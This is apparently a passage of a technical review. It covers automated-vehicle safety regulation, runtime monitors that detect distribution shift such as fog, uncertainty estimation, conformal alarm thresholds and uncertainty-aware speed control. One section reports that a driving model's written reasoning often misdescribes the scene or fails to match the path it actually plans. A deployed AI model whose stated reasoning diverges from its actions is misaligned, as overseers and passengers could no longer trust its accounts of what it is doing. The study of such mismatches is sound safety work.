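No regulation discussed here contains a requirement like the one in the table. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, requires a car to adapt its speed to "inclement weather" and to have strategies, such as slowing down or returning control to the driver, for conditions that shorten its detection range. The manufacturer describes those strategies and an independent technical service assesses them. For critical situations that the regulation doesn't specify, the car must reduce risk at least as well as "a competent and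 careful human driver" could.

The newer global rules extend that comparison to the whole driving task. In June 2026, the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted a global technical regulation on automated driving systems, now GTR No. 26. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), performance must match or exceed that of a competent human driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the manufacturer must show this in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Under the draft, manufacturers also had to avoid unreasonable disruption to traffic flow, which is in effect a minimum performance requirement, though it has no numerical threshold.

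The GTR doesn't bind anyone directly. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road-safety regulator, each country that is party to the underlying agreement starts a process to adopt some or all of the text, and gives written notice if it finds that it cannot. A parallel text, UN Regulation No. 185, is meant for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. It was still a draft in early December 2026. Under the United Nations (2026) notification of 30 July, it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

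The new rules use "mitigated risk condition" where older ones used "minimal risk". According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, a British paper from September 2026 contains unanswered questions about how to define that condition, how to assess its risk and what the car must do afterwards. The answers determine whether a car that has stopped in fog may drive on when the air clears.

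Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", and leaves the detail to a statement of safety principles that ministers must prepare. The wording is close to the test that British courts already apply to careless driving, so judges have long experience of using it to assess people's driving in individual incidents.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA acts mainly after the vehicles are on the road, by investigating defects that pose an unreasonable risk. Its guidance on automated driving is voluntary. GlobalAutoRegs reports that NHTSA began revising this guidance in July 2026 and will take comments until July 2027. The revision may include chapters on safety cases and on the driving skills a system should have. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated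 driving systems* (2026) reports that China, by contrast, is preparing mandatory standards with more detailed technical requirements than the global regulation.

### Fixed numbers or outcomes

If a requirement uses fixed numbers, anyone with the recorded data can tell whether the system complied. UN Regulation No. 157, for example, sets such numbers for vehicles that cut in. If another car moves into the lane while travelling 10 m/s slower, the system must avoid a collision whenever more than about 1.2 s remained before impact as the other car crossed the line and its sideways movement had been visible for at least 0.72 s. It is much less certain how fast a careful driver would go with 60 m of visibility, and one expert could reasonably say 60 km/h and another 75 km/h.

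Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that comparison with a hypothetical driver is "by itself insufficient" without objective criteria. It also warned that without independent review, a safety case could become a documentation exercise, with the manufacturer alone deciding what is safe enough. This objection is strongest in the United States, where no authority has to approve a car before it goes on sale.

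One argument for outcome-based rules is that cars differ in what they can detect. A car with thermal cameras might detect a pedestrian at 120 m in fog that limits another car to 40 m. A single speed limit for fog would slow the first car needlessly and let the second go too fast. Numerical limits can also become outdated. The original version of UN Regulation No. 157 capped automated lane keeping at 60 km/h, and regulators later had to raise the limit to 130 km/h. Only an outcome-based rule can cover a condition that nobody listed. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir credits the "technology neutral" approach of the global rules with helping to prevent fragmented national requirements.

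A requirement can combine the two approaches. The regulator can require that a car be able to stop within its detection range, and let each manufacturer declare the range, the thresholds and the time its car needs. Testers then check that the car meets those figures. UN Regulation No. 157 already works this way for detection range in good conditions. Extending the method to fog would require a declared range for each level of visibility and a track on which to check it. Regulators would still fall back on the comparison with a human driver for unlisted conditions.

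Even this arrangement is harder to apply to end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, a Japanese paper from October 2026 raises concerns about the opacity of their decision-making and proposes that regulators consider whether these systems need their own requirements. Such a model may not explicitly estimate its detection range, so the car would have no value for r in the fog formulas. A tester could still measure the fog and the car's speed from outside, but the manufacturer would have to add a separate component to estimate the range before the car could act on the trigger.

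## Detecting that conditions have changed

A car can meet the fog requirement only if some component detects when conditions have changed. Engineers call this component a runtime monitor because it checks during operation whether the controller is still reliable. A monitor that never raises an alarm has no false alarms but misses every dangerous change, so evaluating a monitor requires both its false alarm rate and its miss rate.

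### Three kinds of monitor

Dario and colleagues sort monitors by what they examine. An ODD monitor compares current conditions, such as position or weather, with the written limits of the ODD. An input monitor compares the camera picture with the training data, without running the model. A model monitor checks the model's internal values or outputs for signs of an error. Many methods that researchers call "out-of-distribution detectors" are model monitors in this scheme. An unusual internal value may result from an unfamiliar picture or from the model's error on a familiar one.

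An operational design domain (ODD) monitor is usually a list of rules, which makes it the easiest kind of monitor to verify. It still has to measure each condition correctly and recognise when the measurements are outside the limits. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) treats these as separate claims to prove for automated trucks. If either step fails, the vehicle keeps driving outside its ODD. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) warns that if something then breaks, it could be "a matter of luck" whether the vehicle can bring itself to a safe stop.

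Dario and colleagues tested one monitor of each kind on a model that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. They trained the model on 6,410 synthetic pictures of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 pictures of 79 other runways. On 20.2% of the test pictures, the model missed the runway, placed it inaccurately or reported one that wasn't there.

The ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angles fitted a standard landing approach. The input monitor measured each picture's brightness, colour saturation, irregularity and amount of edges, and rejected the picture if any of the four was extreme by the standard of the training pictures. For the model monitor, the researchers recorded values from the model's last layer during correct detections, sorted them into groups and put a box around each group. The monitor rejected detections whose values fell outside the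 boxes. Their results work out as follows:

| Monitor | Erroneous pictures rejected | Correct pictures rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | 23% | 20% |
| Input | 20% | 19% |
| Model | 20% | 8% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% |

A monitor that rejected a fifth of all pictures at random would also reject a fifth of the erroneous ones, so the ODD and input monitors did hardly better than chance on these pictures. Dario and colleagues conclude that the three kinds of monitor complement each other, because their separate gains nearly add up. This is weak evidence, because the gains of three random monitors would nearly add up too.

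The researchers then damaged the pictures artificially. In thick fog, the model's error rate rose to 29.3%. The input monitor rejected 96% of the erroneous pictures and 94% of the correct ones, so it detected the fog but did not identify which foggy pictures the model would get wrong. The model monitor rejected 27% of the erroneous pictures and 13% of the correct ones. The written ODD excluded fog, but the ODD monitor could not enforce that because the data included no weather readings.

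An aircraft that discards 95% of its pictures has in effect lost its runway detector. An alarm that lasts as long as the fog may be acceptable for a car that responds only by slowing down. The input monitor's missed errors are more worrying. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, the model's error rate was 38.6%, and the monitor rejected only 16% of the pictures the model got wrong. A car could well encounter similar conditions, since Hodge and colleagues list blurred cameras and worn sensor mountings among the causes of distribution shift.

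### Measuring unfamiliarity

The requirement for unlisted conditions needs an uncertainty score u. One way to get it is to train several networks on the same data, each from a different random starting point, and measure how far they disagree. If M networks give outputs f₁(x) to f_M(x) for a picture x, with mean f̄(x), the score can be their variance:

$$u(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(f_m(x)-\bar f(x)\big)^2.$$

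Training pushes all the networks towards the same answers on the training data, but doesn't force them to agree on other inputs. Suppose five networks estimate the distance to a lorry as 38, 39, 40, 41 and 42 m in clear air. The standard deviation, the square root of u, is 1.4 m. If they give 25, 33, 41, 51 and 60 m in fog, the standard deviation rises to 12.5 m, although the average estimate only changes from 40 to 42 m.

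Dropout sampling imitates this with one network. Dropout randomly switches off some of the network's units at each training step. If the developer leaves it on during use and runs the same picture through the network many times, the outputs vary, and their spread serves as the score. Sinha and colleagues describe both techniques as approximations to a full Bayesian calculation, which takes too much computation for large models.

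Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested whether such scores can identify planned paths that lead to a collision. Their main measure, which this section calls the ranking score, is the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 50%. For the planner UniAD, dropout sampling had a ranking score of 64% on recorded drives and 50% in simulated dangerous scenes.

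An ensemble of five networks did better on the recorded drives, scoring 82% for UniAD and 70% for another planner, VAD. Each network applied a rule that checks whether its planned path overlaps the predicted positions of other road users. A single network with the same rule scored 79% and 72%, so the other four added little. The spread of planned paths measures a planner's uncertainty about where to go, and it can be small even when the paths lead into a vehicle that the planner has not detected.

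Even a useful uncertainty score may not give the size of the error. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026), an ensemble ranked its errors correctly under a severe shift but underestimated their size. A developer could still choose an alarm threshold by experiment, but shouldn't use a spread of 12.5 m directly as a safety margin.

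An autoencoder is a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the picture from them. After training on familiar scenes, it tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, so its reconstruction error measures how unfamiliar a picture is. Chen and colleagues used a common cut-off, the 99th percentile of the errors on the training pictures, which by definition flags 1% of those pictures. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, trained two autoencoders on about 126,000 simulated camera pictures. One flagged three of nine unsafe planned paths along with 16 of 91 safe ones, and the other flagged none of the unsafe paths.

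A monitor can also measure how far a new scene is from the training scenes, using the network's features. These are the internal values the network produces as it processes a picture or laser scan, and similar scenes tend to have similar features. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, summarised each laser scan as 3,200 features and measured its average squared distance to the 50 nearest training scans on which the detector had missed nothing. This distance had a ranking score of 62% for missed objects. The detector's own confidence scored 44%, worse than guessing, probably because scans with a missed object usually contain more objects, and the detector is very confident about at least one of them.

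When Yatbaz and colleagues trained a small network on examples of missed objects, the ranking score rose to 70%. The monitor is still far from usable as the only safeguard, because to catch 95% of the scans with a missed object, it would have to flag 76% of the scans without one.

In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) also found that monitors trained on failures beat monitors that measure novelty. For a model that maps lanes, the best novelty monitor had a ranking score of 73%. A trained monitor scored 78% when it used the model's internal values and 83% when it used only the model's outputs. For VAD, a monitor that used the planned path, the car's motion and the driving command scored 92%, compared with 87% for one that used internal values. A developer might therefore try the simpler output monitor first.

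Trained monitors need examples of failure, which come from conditions that someone has already recorded. Both studies tested on recordings from the same collections as the training data, so the results don't show how well a trained monitor would work in fog if its training data contained none. Reconstruction error and feature distance need no examples of failure, which is a reason to keep them despite their lower scores.

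### Taking a threshold from data

Conformal prediction is a method for turning a score into an alarm threshold with a guaranteed error rate. The developer first collects n calibration drives that went well and were not used for training, and records the highest score on each. The developer then chooses an acceptable share α of false alarms, sorts the n scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

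$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean "round up". *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives this formula. With 199 drives and α = 5%, k is 190.

The guarantee holds because the score of a new ordinary drive from the same source as the other 199 is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. The score exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a 5% chance of happening. This requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but the drives must be exchangeable, which *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as having a joint distribution that stays the same when their order changes.

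The same argument can limit missed dangers. Suppose the developer has N examples that ended badly and sets the threshold at the lowest score among them. A new dangerous case then has at most a 1/(N+1) chance of scoring below the threshold and being missed. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) used 25 unsafe drone flights, so the lowest miss rate it could guarantee was 1 in 26, or 3.8%. Guaranteeing a miss rate of 0.1% would take 999 dangerous examples. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to driver warnings and robotic grasping. The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, so a detector with a poor score could meet it by flagging nearly every drive.

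The counting argument fails in fog because a foggy drive doesn't come from the same source as the clear-air calibration drives, so its score is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. A monitor with a guaranteed 5% false-alarm rate could raise an alarm on almost every drive in harmless fog. Similarly, a predicted range for another car's future position that contained the true position 95% of the time in clear air may contain it much less often in fog. The car's own response can have a similar effect. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that changing the safety margins changes the system's behaviour, and therefore its later scores.

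One repair gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new conditions. This fails when too few cases resemble them. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, the weighted method gave no range for up to 76% of points, even under a mild shift. Another repair, described in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), widens the range enough to cover any shift up to an assumed size, so the developer must guess how different the worst fog will be.

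Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the range during use. After each prediction, the method updates its working error rate α_t:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

Here err_t is 1 if the true outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. A lower α_t gives a wider range. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, one miss lowers α_t by 0.0095 and one hit raises it by 0.0005. These changes balance at 19 hits per miss, which is the intended 5% miss rate. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) presents a later version that also bounds the error over shorter periods, without needing to know the size of the shift in advance.

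Adaptive methods suit predictions the car can soon check, such as where another vehicle will be in one second. If the predicted range keeps widening, this suggests something is wrong. Adaptive methods can't correct a detector that misses a pedestrian, because the car doesn't receive the correct answer in time.

### Checking a driving model against its own reasoning

Some recent driving models, known as vision-language-action models, produce written reasoning along with a planned path, so a monitor can check whether the path carries out the manoeuvre stated in the text. Yu and colleagues labelled 150 pairs of text and path from Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from Nvidia. In 50 pairs the text was unreliable, usually because it didn't match the scene. In one example, it described a vehicle in the next lane as being ahead. In 26 of the other 100 pairs, the path didn't match the text. Seven of those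 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched.

Their monitor passes the text and path to a second AI model, which scores how well they agree from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm. At first the second model received only the path's coordinates. These can mislead on a bend, because a car that moves left within a lane curving right still ends up to the right of its original heading. Yu and colleagues then added the path's distance from the centre of the lane. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the second model, false alarms fell from 15 to 4 among the 74 matching pairs, and mismatches caught rose from 18 to 21 of 26. The improved monitor flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths, but also 18 of the 91 safe ones.

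Checking every plan is difficult because Alpamayo can produce ten a second. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash typically took 3.75 seconds per check, so it could check only about one plan in 38. Jev 1.14, a model that chooses between fixed answers without writing text, took about a tenth of a second but wrongly flagged 22 of the 74 matching pairs. Yu and colleagues did not time Opus.

These results also depend on people first removing the unreliable texts, which nobody would do on the road. *Commit2Drive* (2026) reports that audits of similar models often find reasoning that doesn't fit the scene or has little connection with the path. If a model fails to recognise an obstacle, the text may not mention it and the path may not avoid it, so the two would still agree.

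*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) trains a monitor for vision-language-action models that gives each moment of a robot's run a failure score, and uses conformal prediction on successful runs to set a threshold that varies over the run. The false-alarm guarantee again requires exchangeable runs, and the calibration runs can't include tasks the robot has never attempted. A monitor can also use a technique borrowed from testing, making a known change to the image and checking that the output changes as it should.

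### From error rates to alarms per hour

A monitor that makes 10 checks a second makes 36,000 an hour. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would raise about 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. The 1% limit suggested earlier for unlisted conditions would therefore be much too loose if it applied to each check. If one check in 10,000 falls in a dangerous situation and the monitor flags 95% of those, it would raise about 3.4 true alarms an hour, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

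Requiring several alarms in a row reduces false alarms by less than it would if they were independent, because errors on successive pictures are correlated and one false alarm is likely to follow another. With independent false alarms, requiring two in a row would leave about 3.6 an hour, and requiring three would leave one every 28 hours. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, found that large errors in predicting other vehicles' movements cluster in time, for instance in dense traffic, even when nothing is out-of-distribution.

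Suppose each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another at the next check. False alarms then come in runs that average ten checks, so the 360 an hour form 36 runs. Requiring three alarms in a row removes only the runs of one or two and leaves 29 an hour, about 800 times as many as there would be if false alarms were independent. Reducing that to one an hour would require 35 alarms in a row, which delays the response by 3.4 seconds. A car at 122 km/h travels 115 m in that time.

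Yu and colleagues tried this rule on 92 of their pairs, using a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, for the check. Requiring two alarms in a row cut the false alarms from 16 to 2, fewer than would be expected if errors on the two checks were independent. The small model's answers vary from one run to the next, and the second check probably removed many of the random errors. Requiring a third alarm removed neither of the remaining two. Of the 25 real mismatches, the check caught 22 when one alarm was enough, 15 when two were required, and 11 when three were required.

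In *LSRE* (2025), a filter over time reduced the share of frames with false alarms from 8.29% to 0.98% in half an hour of simulated ordinary driving. At 10 checks a second, a rate of 0.98% is still about 350 falsely flagged frames an hour, though these frames may belong to far fewer separate alarms.

Guo and Su add up evidence instead of counting alarms. For each short block of time they measure D, how far the pattern of recent prediction errors differs from the usual pattern, including its usual spells of large errors. They subtract an allowance ζ and keep a running total that can't fall below zero:

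$$W_k = \max\{0,\; W_{k-1} + D_k - \zeta\}.$$

The detector raises an alarm when the running total W passes a threshold b. With ζ = 0.2 and b = 1, blocks with D = 0.1 leave W at zero, while blocks with D = 0.5 add 0.3 each and trigger an alarm on the fourth. At a setting that caught 95% of the changes, the detector had a false-alarm rate of 24% on motorway data and 39% in dense city traffic. The better of two methods that judged each moment separately had rates of 57% and 73%.

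Xiong and colleagues counted false alarms as separate events, which is closer to what a passenger would experience. Their best monitor learned to predict collisions from the planner's internal values and planned movements. Depending on the planner, it caught 34 to 54% of the situations in which the planned path led to a collision when they allowed one false alarm every two minutes, and 71 to 84% when they allowed one every 30 seconds. Their 50 minutes of test driving was far too little to measure a rate as low as one false alarm an hour.

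### Setting the threshold by cost

Let p be the chance that a situation is dangerous, given the monitor's score. Let C_F be the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a missed change. If an alarm averts the whole of C_M, raising one is worthwhile when pC_M is greater than (1 − p)C_F, which means when

$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}.$$

If missing a change is 1,000 times as bad as slowing down unnecessarily, the car should slow whenever the probability that conditions have changed exceeds about 0.1%. If the car can respond only with an emergency stop in a live lane, and an unnecessary stop is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary slowdown, the threshold rises to 4.8%. A car with both options can therefore stop only on strong evidence but slow down on weak evidence, because many false alarms are tolerable if each delays the car by a few seconds.

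Yu and colleagues found that a stricter alarm threshold made a larger share of alarms correct but missed more mismatches. When only the lowest agreement score raised an alarm, 77 to 88% of alarms were correct, but the monitor caught only 27 to 42% of mismatches. When any score below 5 raised an alarm, the monitor caught at least 92% of mismatches, but only 30 to 45% of alarms were correct. Yu and colleagues suggest the strict setting for a disruptive response, such as a fallback manoeuvre, and the loose one for logging plans for later review. A setting in between would suit gentle slowing.

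The formula requires a reliable value of p. A developer can estimate p from recorded drives by counting how often each score preceded trouble, but that estimate may be wrong after conditions change, which is when the car needs it.

### Changes that scores don't reveal

A threshold can't separate a dangerous situation from ordinary driving if both get the same score. Five networks trained on roads without carnival floats may all predict, with little disagreement, that the road is clear when a float is ahead. Guo and Su note that predictions of other vehicles' paths can stay plausible while becoming much less accurate, with no rise in reported uncertainty.

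Slow drift, such as the gradual wear of a drone's motors, is also hard to detect because each flight closely resembles the one before. A threshold that adapts to recent flights also adapts to the wear. Guo and Su's running total stays near zero as long as each deviation is below the allowance. To detect the wear, the monitor needs a fixed reference, such as the drone's response to the same commands when it was new.

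Sometimes the input looks familiar but its meaning has changed. Black ice can look like wet asphalt, so a monitor that examines only images can't tell them apart. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* describes shifts that the inputs don't reveal as the most dangerous kind for a model in use. Detecting such a shift requires comparing predictions with results, as a car does when it brakes gently to test the grip.

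Harmless novelty causes the opposite error, a false alarm. For example, the runway input monitor rejected nearly all the foggy pictures for which the model's output was correct. Chen and colleagues tried to reduce false alarms by training a second network to predict the steering error. Its inputs are a summary of the steering decision and a map of the image regions that most influenced that decision. An unusual billboard should then change the prediction only if it affects the steering. However, the map may also omit an unfamiliar obstacle that should influence the steering but doesn't.

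## Controllers that slow themselves

A monitor's alarm slows a car only if something acts on it. A controller can act on uncertainty by including it in the calculation that chooses the car's speed. It then slows the car slightly when uncertainty rises slightly, and speeds up again when uncertainty falls. This requires no second controller, but a poor uncertainty estimate will lead to a poor choice of speed.

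### Putting a price on a possible collision

Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) proposed an early version of this idea in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*. In reinforcement learning, a controller improves by trial and reward, so a robot that learns to avoid obstacles this way has to hit some of them. Kahn and colleagues wanted those collisions to happen at low speed.

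Their robot uses several neural networks. Each takes a camera image and a planned sequence of movements, and gives a score f that is higher when a collision is more likely. The logistic function L(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y)) turns a score into a probability. The robot calculates the mean of the scores, E[f], and their standard deviation, sd[f], which measures how far the networks disagree. The risk-averse collision estimate is

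$$\tilde P = L\big(\mathrm{E}[f] + \lambda\,\mathrm{sd}[f]\big),$$

where λ sets how heavily disagreement counts. Kahn and colleagues measure the disagreement before applying L because L flattens large differences. Scores of −8, −6 and −4 are far apart, but they all become probabilities below 2%.

The robot then chooses the movement with the lowest total cost. For a speed v, the cost is

$$C(v) = C_{\text{task}}(v) + \tilde P\, c\, v^2 .$$

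The first term penalizes poor task performance, such as flying too slowly. The second is the collision estimate multiplied by a penalty that grows with the square of speed and is weighted by c.

Suppose a robot should travel at 10 m/s, so that its task cost is (v − 10)², with c = 4 and λ = 1. If the collision estimate is the same at every speed, the cheapest speed is 10/(1 + 4P̃):

| Mean score | Standard deviation | Collision estimate | Chosen speed |
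|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | ignored | 4.7% | 8.4 m/s |
| −3 | 0.5 | 7.6% | 7.7 m/s |
| −3 | 2.5 | 37.8% | 4.0 m/s |
| −6 | 2.5 | 2.9% | 9.0 m/s |

Strong disagreement more than halves the speed when the mean score is −3 but has little effect when it is −6, so networks that are wrong in the same direction can cancel most of the caution. The formula also never stops the robot, because it penalizes collisions but doesn't forbid them. Even if a collision is certain, the optimal speed is 2 m/s. That suits a small robot that learns from gentle bumps, but not a car approaching a pedestrian.

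Kahn and colleagues tested the method on a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), a real quadrotor and a model car. The simulated quadrotor had to fly past one cylindrical obstacle at 0.5 m/s, using 16-by-16-pixel images. They repeated the training five times for each setting. When λ was zero, the quadrotor nearly reached the target speed but collided at high speed while learning. Higher values of λ made the collisions slower, but setting λ too high also reduced the final speed.

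To test whether any penalty on speed would make the robot safer, Kahn and colleagues replaced the disagreement term with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 slowed the quadrotor without making it safer. A constant of 100 made it much safer but also much slower. This suggests that the disagreement term helped by slowing the quadrotor in the right places. Raising the collision weight while ignoring uncertainty did not reduce crashes, probably because a heavier weight has little effect where the networks wrongly put the chance of a collision near zero.

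The real quadrotor had a target speed of 1.6 m/s and again faced one obstacle. A human pilot took over when a crash was imminent, and the researchers counted each takeover as a collision. Over five repetitions, the version with λ = 2 had substantially fewer collisions than the one with λ = 0, especially at high speed, but it did not fully learn to fly at the target speed. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the controller's uncertainty estimates may have been too pessimistic, which would make a robot always too cautious.

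The evidence from the model car is weaker. With a target of 1.2 m/s, the version that used uncertainty had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s and reached similar speeds. But Kahn and colleagues ran each version only twice, for about 15 minutes each time, so the difference could easily be due to chance. After training, both versions completed almost 70% of their runs without a collision.

All these comparisons count crashes during training on a course that stayed the same. They show that a robot can be careful where it has little experience, but not that a fully trained controller will slow down when fog arrives.

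### Scaling speed by uncertainty

Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, applied uncertainty to the speed of a full racing vehicle, built for a student competition in which coloured cones mark the track. A neural network looks at the camera image and sorts the track ahead into seven classes: straight, or an easy, medium or hard turn to the left or right. Another part of the software plans the path and requests a speed. The car then reduces that speed according to the entropy of the network's answer,

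$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{7} p_i \log_2 p_i ,$$

where p_i is the probability of class i. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and 2.81 bits when all seven are equally likely. An entropy of H is the same as being undecided between 2^H equally likely classes, which makes the researchers' five speed levels easier to interpret:

| Entropy | Speed allowed | Equivalent number of equally likely classes |
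|---|---|---|
| Below 2.2 | 100% of request | Up to 4.6 |
| 2.2 to 2.3 | 90% | 4.6 to 4.9 |
| 2.3 to 2.4 | 80% | 4.9 to 5.3 |
| 2.4 to 2.6 | 60% | 5.3 to 6.1 |
| 2.6 or more | Stop | More than 6 |

These thresholds are lenient enough that the car keeps its full speed even when the network is as uncertain as it would be if four layouts were equally likely. When the network mistook a hard right turn for an easy left one, its entropy averaged 2.31, which would slow the car by only a fifth. On ordinary test pictures, it chose the right class 75.5% of the time, compared with 67.9% for a standard network.

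Manchingal and colleagues recorded the requested and reduced wheel speeds on the vehicle. On a regular track, the two speeds were close for about the first 35 seconds. The car then slowed briefly at more complex turns, and between about 50 and 80 seconds it slowed more and at times nearly stopped. On a track with fallen and randomly placed cones, entropy often exceeded 2.6 between about 15 and 45 seconds, and the speed repeatedly dropped to near zero.

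In the recordings, the car slowed when entropy rose, and it did so more on the confusing track. Manchingal and colleagues don't report crashes, departures from the track or lap times, so it is unclear whether the car was safer or how much time it lost. The near-stops on the regular track look like false alarms. The speed levels have no hysteresis, so an entropy that wavers around 2.6 would make the car alternate between stopping and driving at 60% of the requested speed.

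*Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a simpler rule in a driving simulator. The driving model generates a set of possible paths, each of which implies a speed. If the variance of these speeds exceeds a threshold, the car brakes towards a stop. The variance can be high because the scene is unfamiliar or because two actions are reasonable. At a gap in traffic, for example, the car might go in half the paths and wait in the other half. Braking may be sensible there, but the rule would also stop a car on an empty road if half the paths implied 40 km/h and half implied 80 km/h.

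The variance rule and the racing car's speed levels both treat uncertainty itself as the danger. Gibson, Vlahov and colleagues (2026), in *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control*, found that a direct penalty on uncertainty was hard to tune for a full-size off-road vehicle. A fast vehicle's future position is always quite uncertain, but this does no harm in an open field. Their controller therefore penalises uncertainty only where it could lead to a bad outcome.

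The controller considers about 18,000 possible sequences of steering, throttle and brake commands, each lasting five seconds. For each sequence, a learned model predicts the vehicle's most likely motion and the spread around it. The controller then checks nine versions of the vehicle at each moment: the most likely one, and eight with its position, heading or speed shifted by two standard deviations. It uses the penalty for the worst of the nine at that moment.

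Suppose a planned path passes a tree with 1 m to spare, and the standard deviation of the vehicle's sideways position is 0.3 m at 5 m/s and 0.8 m at 10 m/s. Two standard deviations are 0.6 m at the lower speed, which fits within the gap, and 1.6 m at the higher speed, which includes a collision, so the vehicle slows near the tree. If there is no tree, the same spread doesn't lead to a collision and the vehicle can drive at 10 m/s.

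The new controller replaces most of the hand-written speed limits in earlier versions of the software. Those limits depended on how near or how numerous the hazards were. Gibson and colleagues report that the new controller drives faster and more safely than the old one, and they tested it on a 3.5 km route over varied terrain. They kept some limits on slopes, partly because vegetation can distort the vehicle's estimate of the ground. For example, the limit falls from 6 to 2 m/s as the vehicle's sideways tilt rises from about 9° to 17°.

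Gibson and colleagues acknowledge that their model estimates mainly randomness, not model uncertainty. They expect it to have learned an average spread over all its training terrain, because it receives no information about the type of ground. On a surface more slippery than that average, such as ice, the predicted spread would be too small and the vehicle would drive too fast, even though this kind of controller can slow sensibly for a narrow gap.

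### Learning caution in training

While driving, the controllers above calculate how careful to be. A developer can also try to train a controller to drive slowly in risky places without a separate calculation.

Constrained reinforcement learning gives the controller a reward to maximise and a limit on a separate safety cost, such as the number of times it comes too close to an obstacle. Write J_R for the average reward, J_C for the average cost and d for the limit. A common method combines them using a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as the price of one unit of cost:

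$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\}.$$

This λ is unrelated to the λ in the formula from Kahn and colleagues. Training alternates between improving the controller π with λ held fixed and adjusting λ, which rises when the cost exceeds the limit and falls when the cost is below it. The number η sets the size of each adjustment.

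For example, a car might control only its speed v, in metres per second. Its reward is v, and it breaks a safety rule v²/100 times per 100 km. The controller maximises the reward minus λ times this violation rate. If λ is 1, the best speed is 50 m/s, which gives 25 violations per 100 km. If the limit is one violation per 100 km, λ rises until it reaches 5, where the best speed is 10 m/s and the car meets the limit exactly.

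In practice, if η is too large, the penalty can overshoot and the car crawls. If η is too small, the controller breaks the rule for much of its training. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) found that the results of two such methods, RCPO and PPO-Lagrangian, varied significantly with η. Neither method met the paper's limit of zero violations. Depending on the task, RCPO still broke the safety rule in 0.6 to 2.5% of time steps near the end of training, and PPO-Lagrangian in 1.1 to 13.4%.

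A limit on the average can also hide high risk on rare trips, as the first section explained. An alternative is to train the controller on its worst outcomes. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst share of outcomes, for example the worst 5%. Suppose a fast controller finishes 98 of 100 trips at a cost of 10 and crashes on the other two at a cost of 200, while a slow controller finishes every trip at a cost of 14. The fast one has the lower average, 13.8. But its five worst trips cost 86 on average, compared with 14 for the slow one, so training on the worst 5% favours the slow controller. (The off-road controller's rule of using the worst of nine versions is the extreme form of CVaR.)

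Training may not include the worst outcomes that occur on the road. If the two crashes happen only in fog and the simulator has no fog, the fast controller gets a penalty of 10 on every simulated trip and looks better than the slow one by either measure.

Hoel (2021), in *Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving using Reinforcement Learning*, combines a method for handling risky outcomes with a check for unfamiliar situations. Several networks each estimate the full range of results an action might have. The spread within each estimate represents randomness, such as whether a car will emerge from behind a building, and disagreement between the networks represents model uncertainty. Hoel tested the controller only in simulation, at intersections with blocked views. It used the spread to balance risk against time and the disagreement to identify situations it had not been trained for, in which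 a backup policy could take over.

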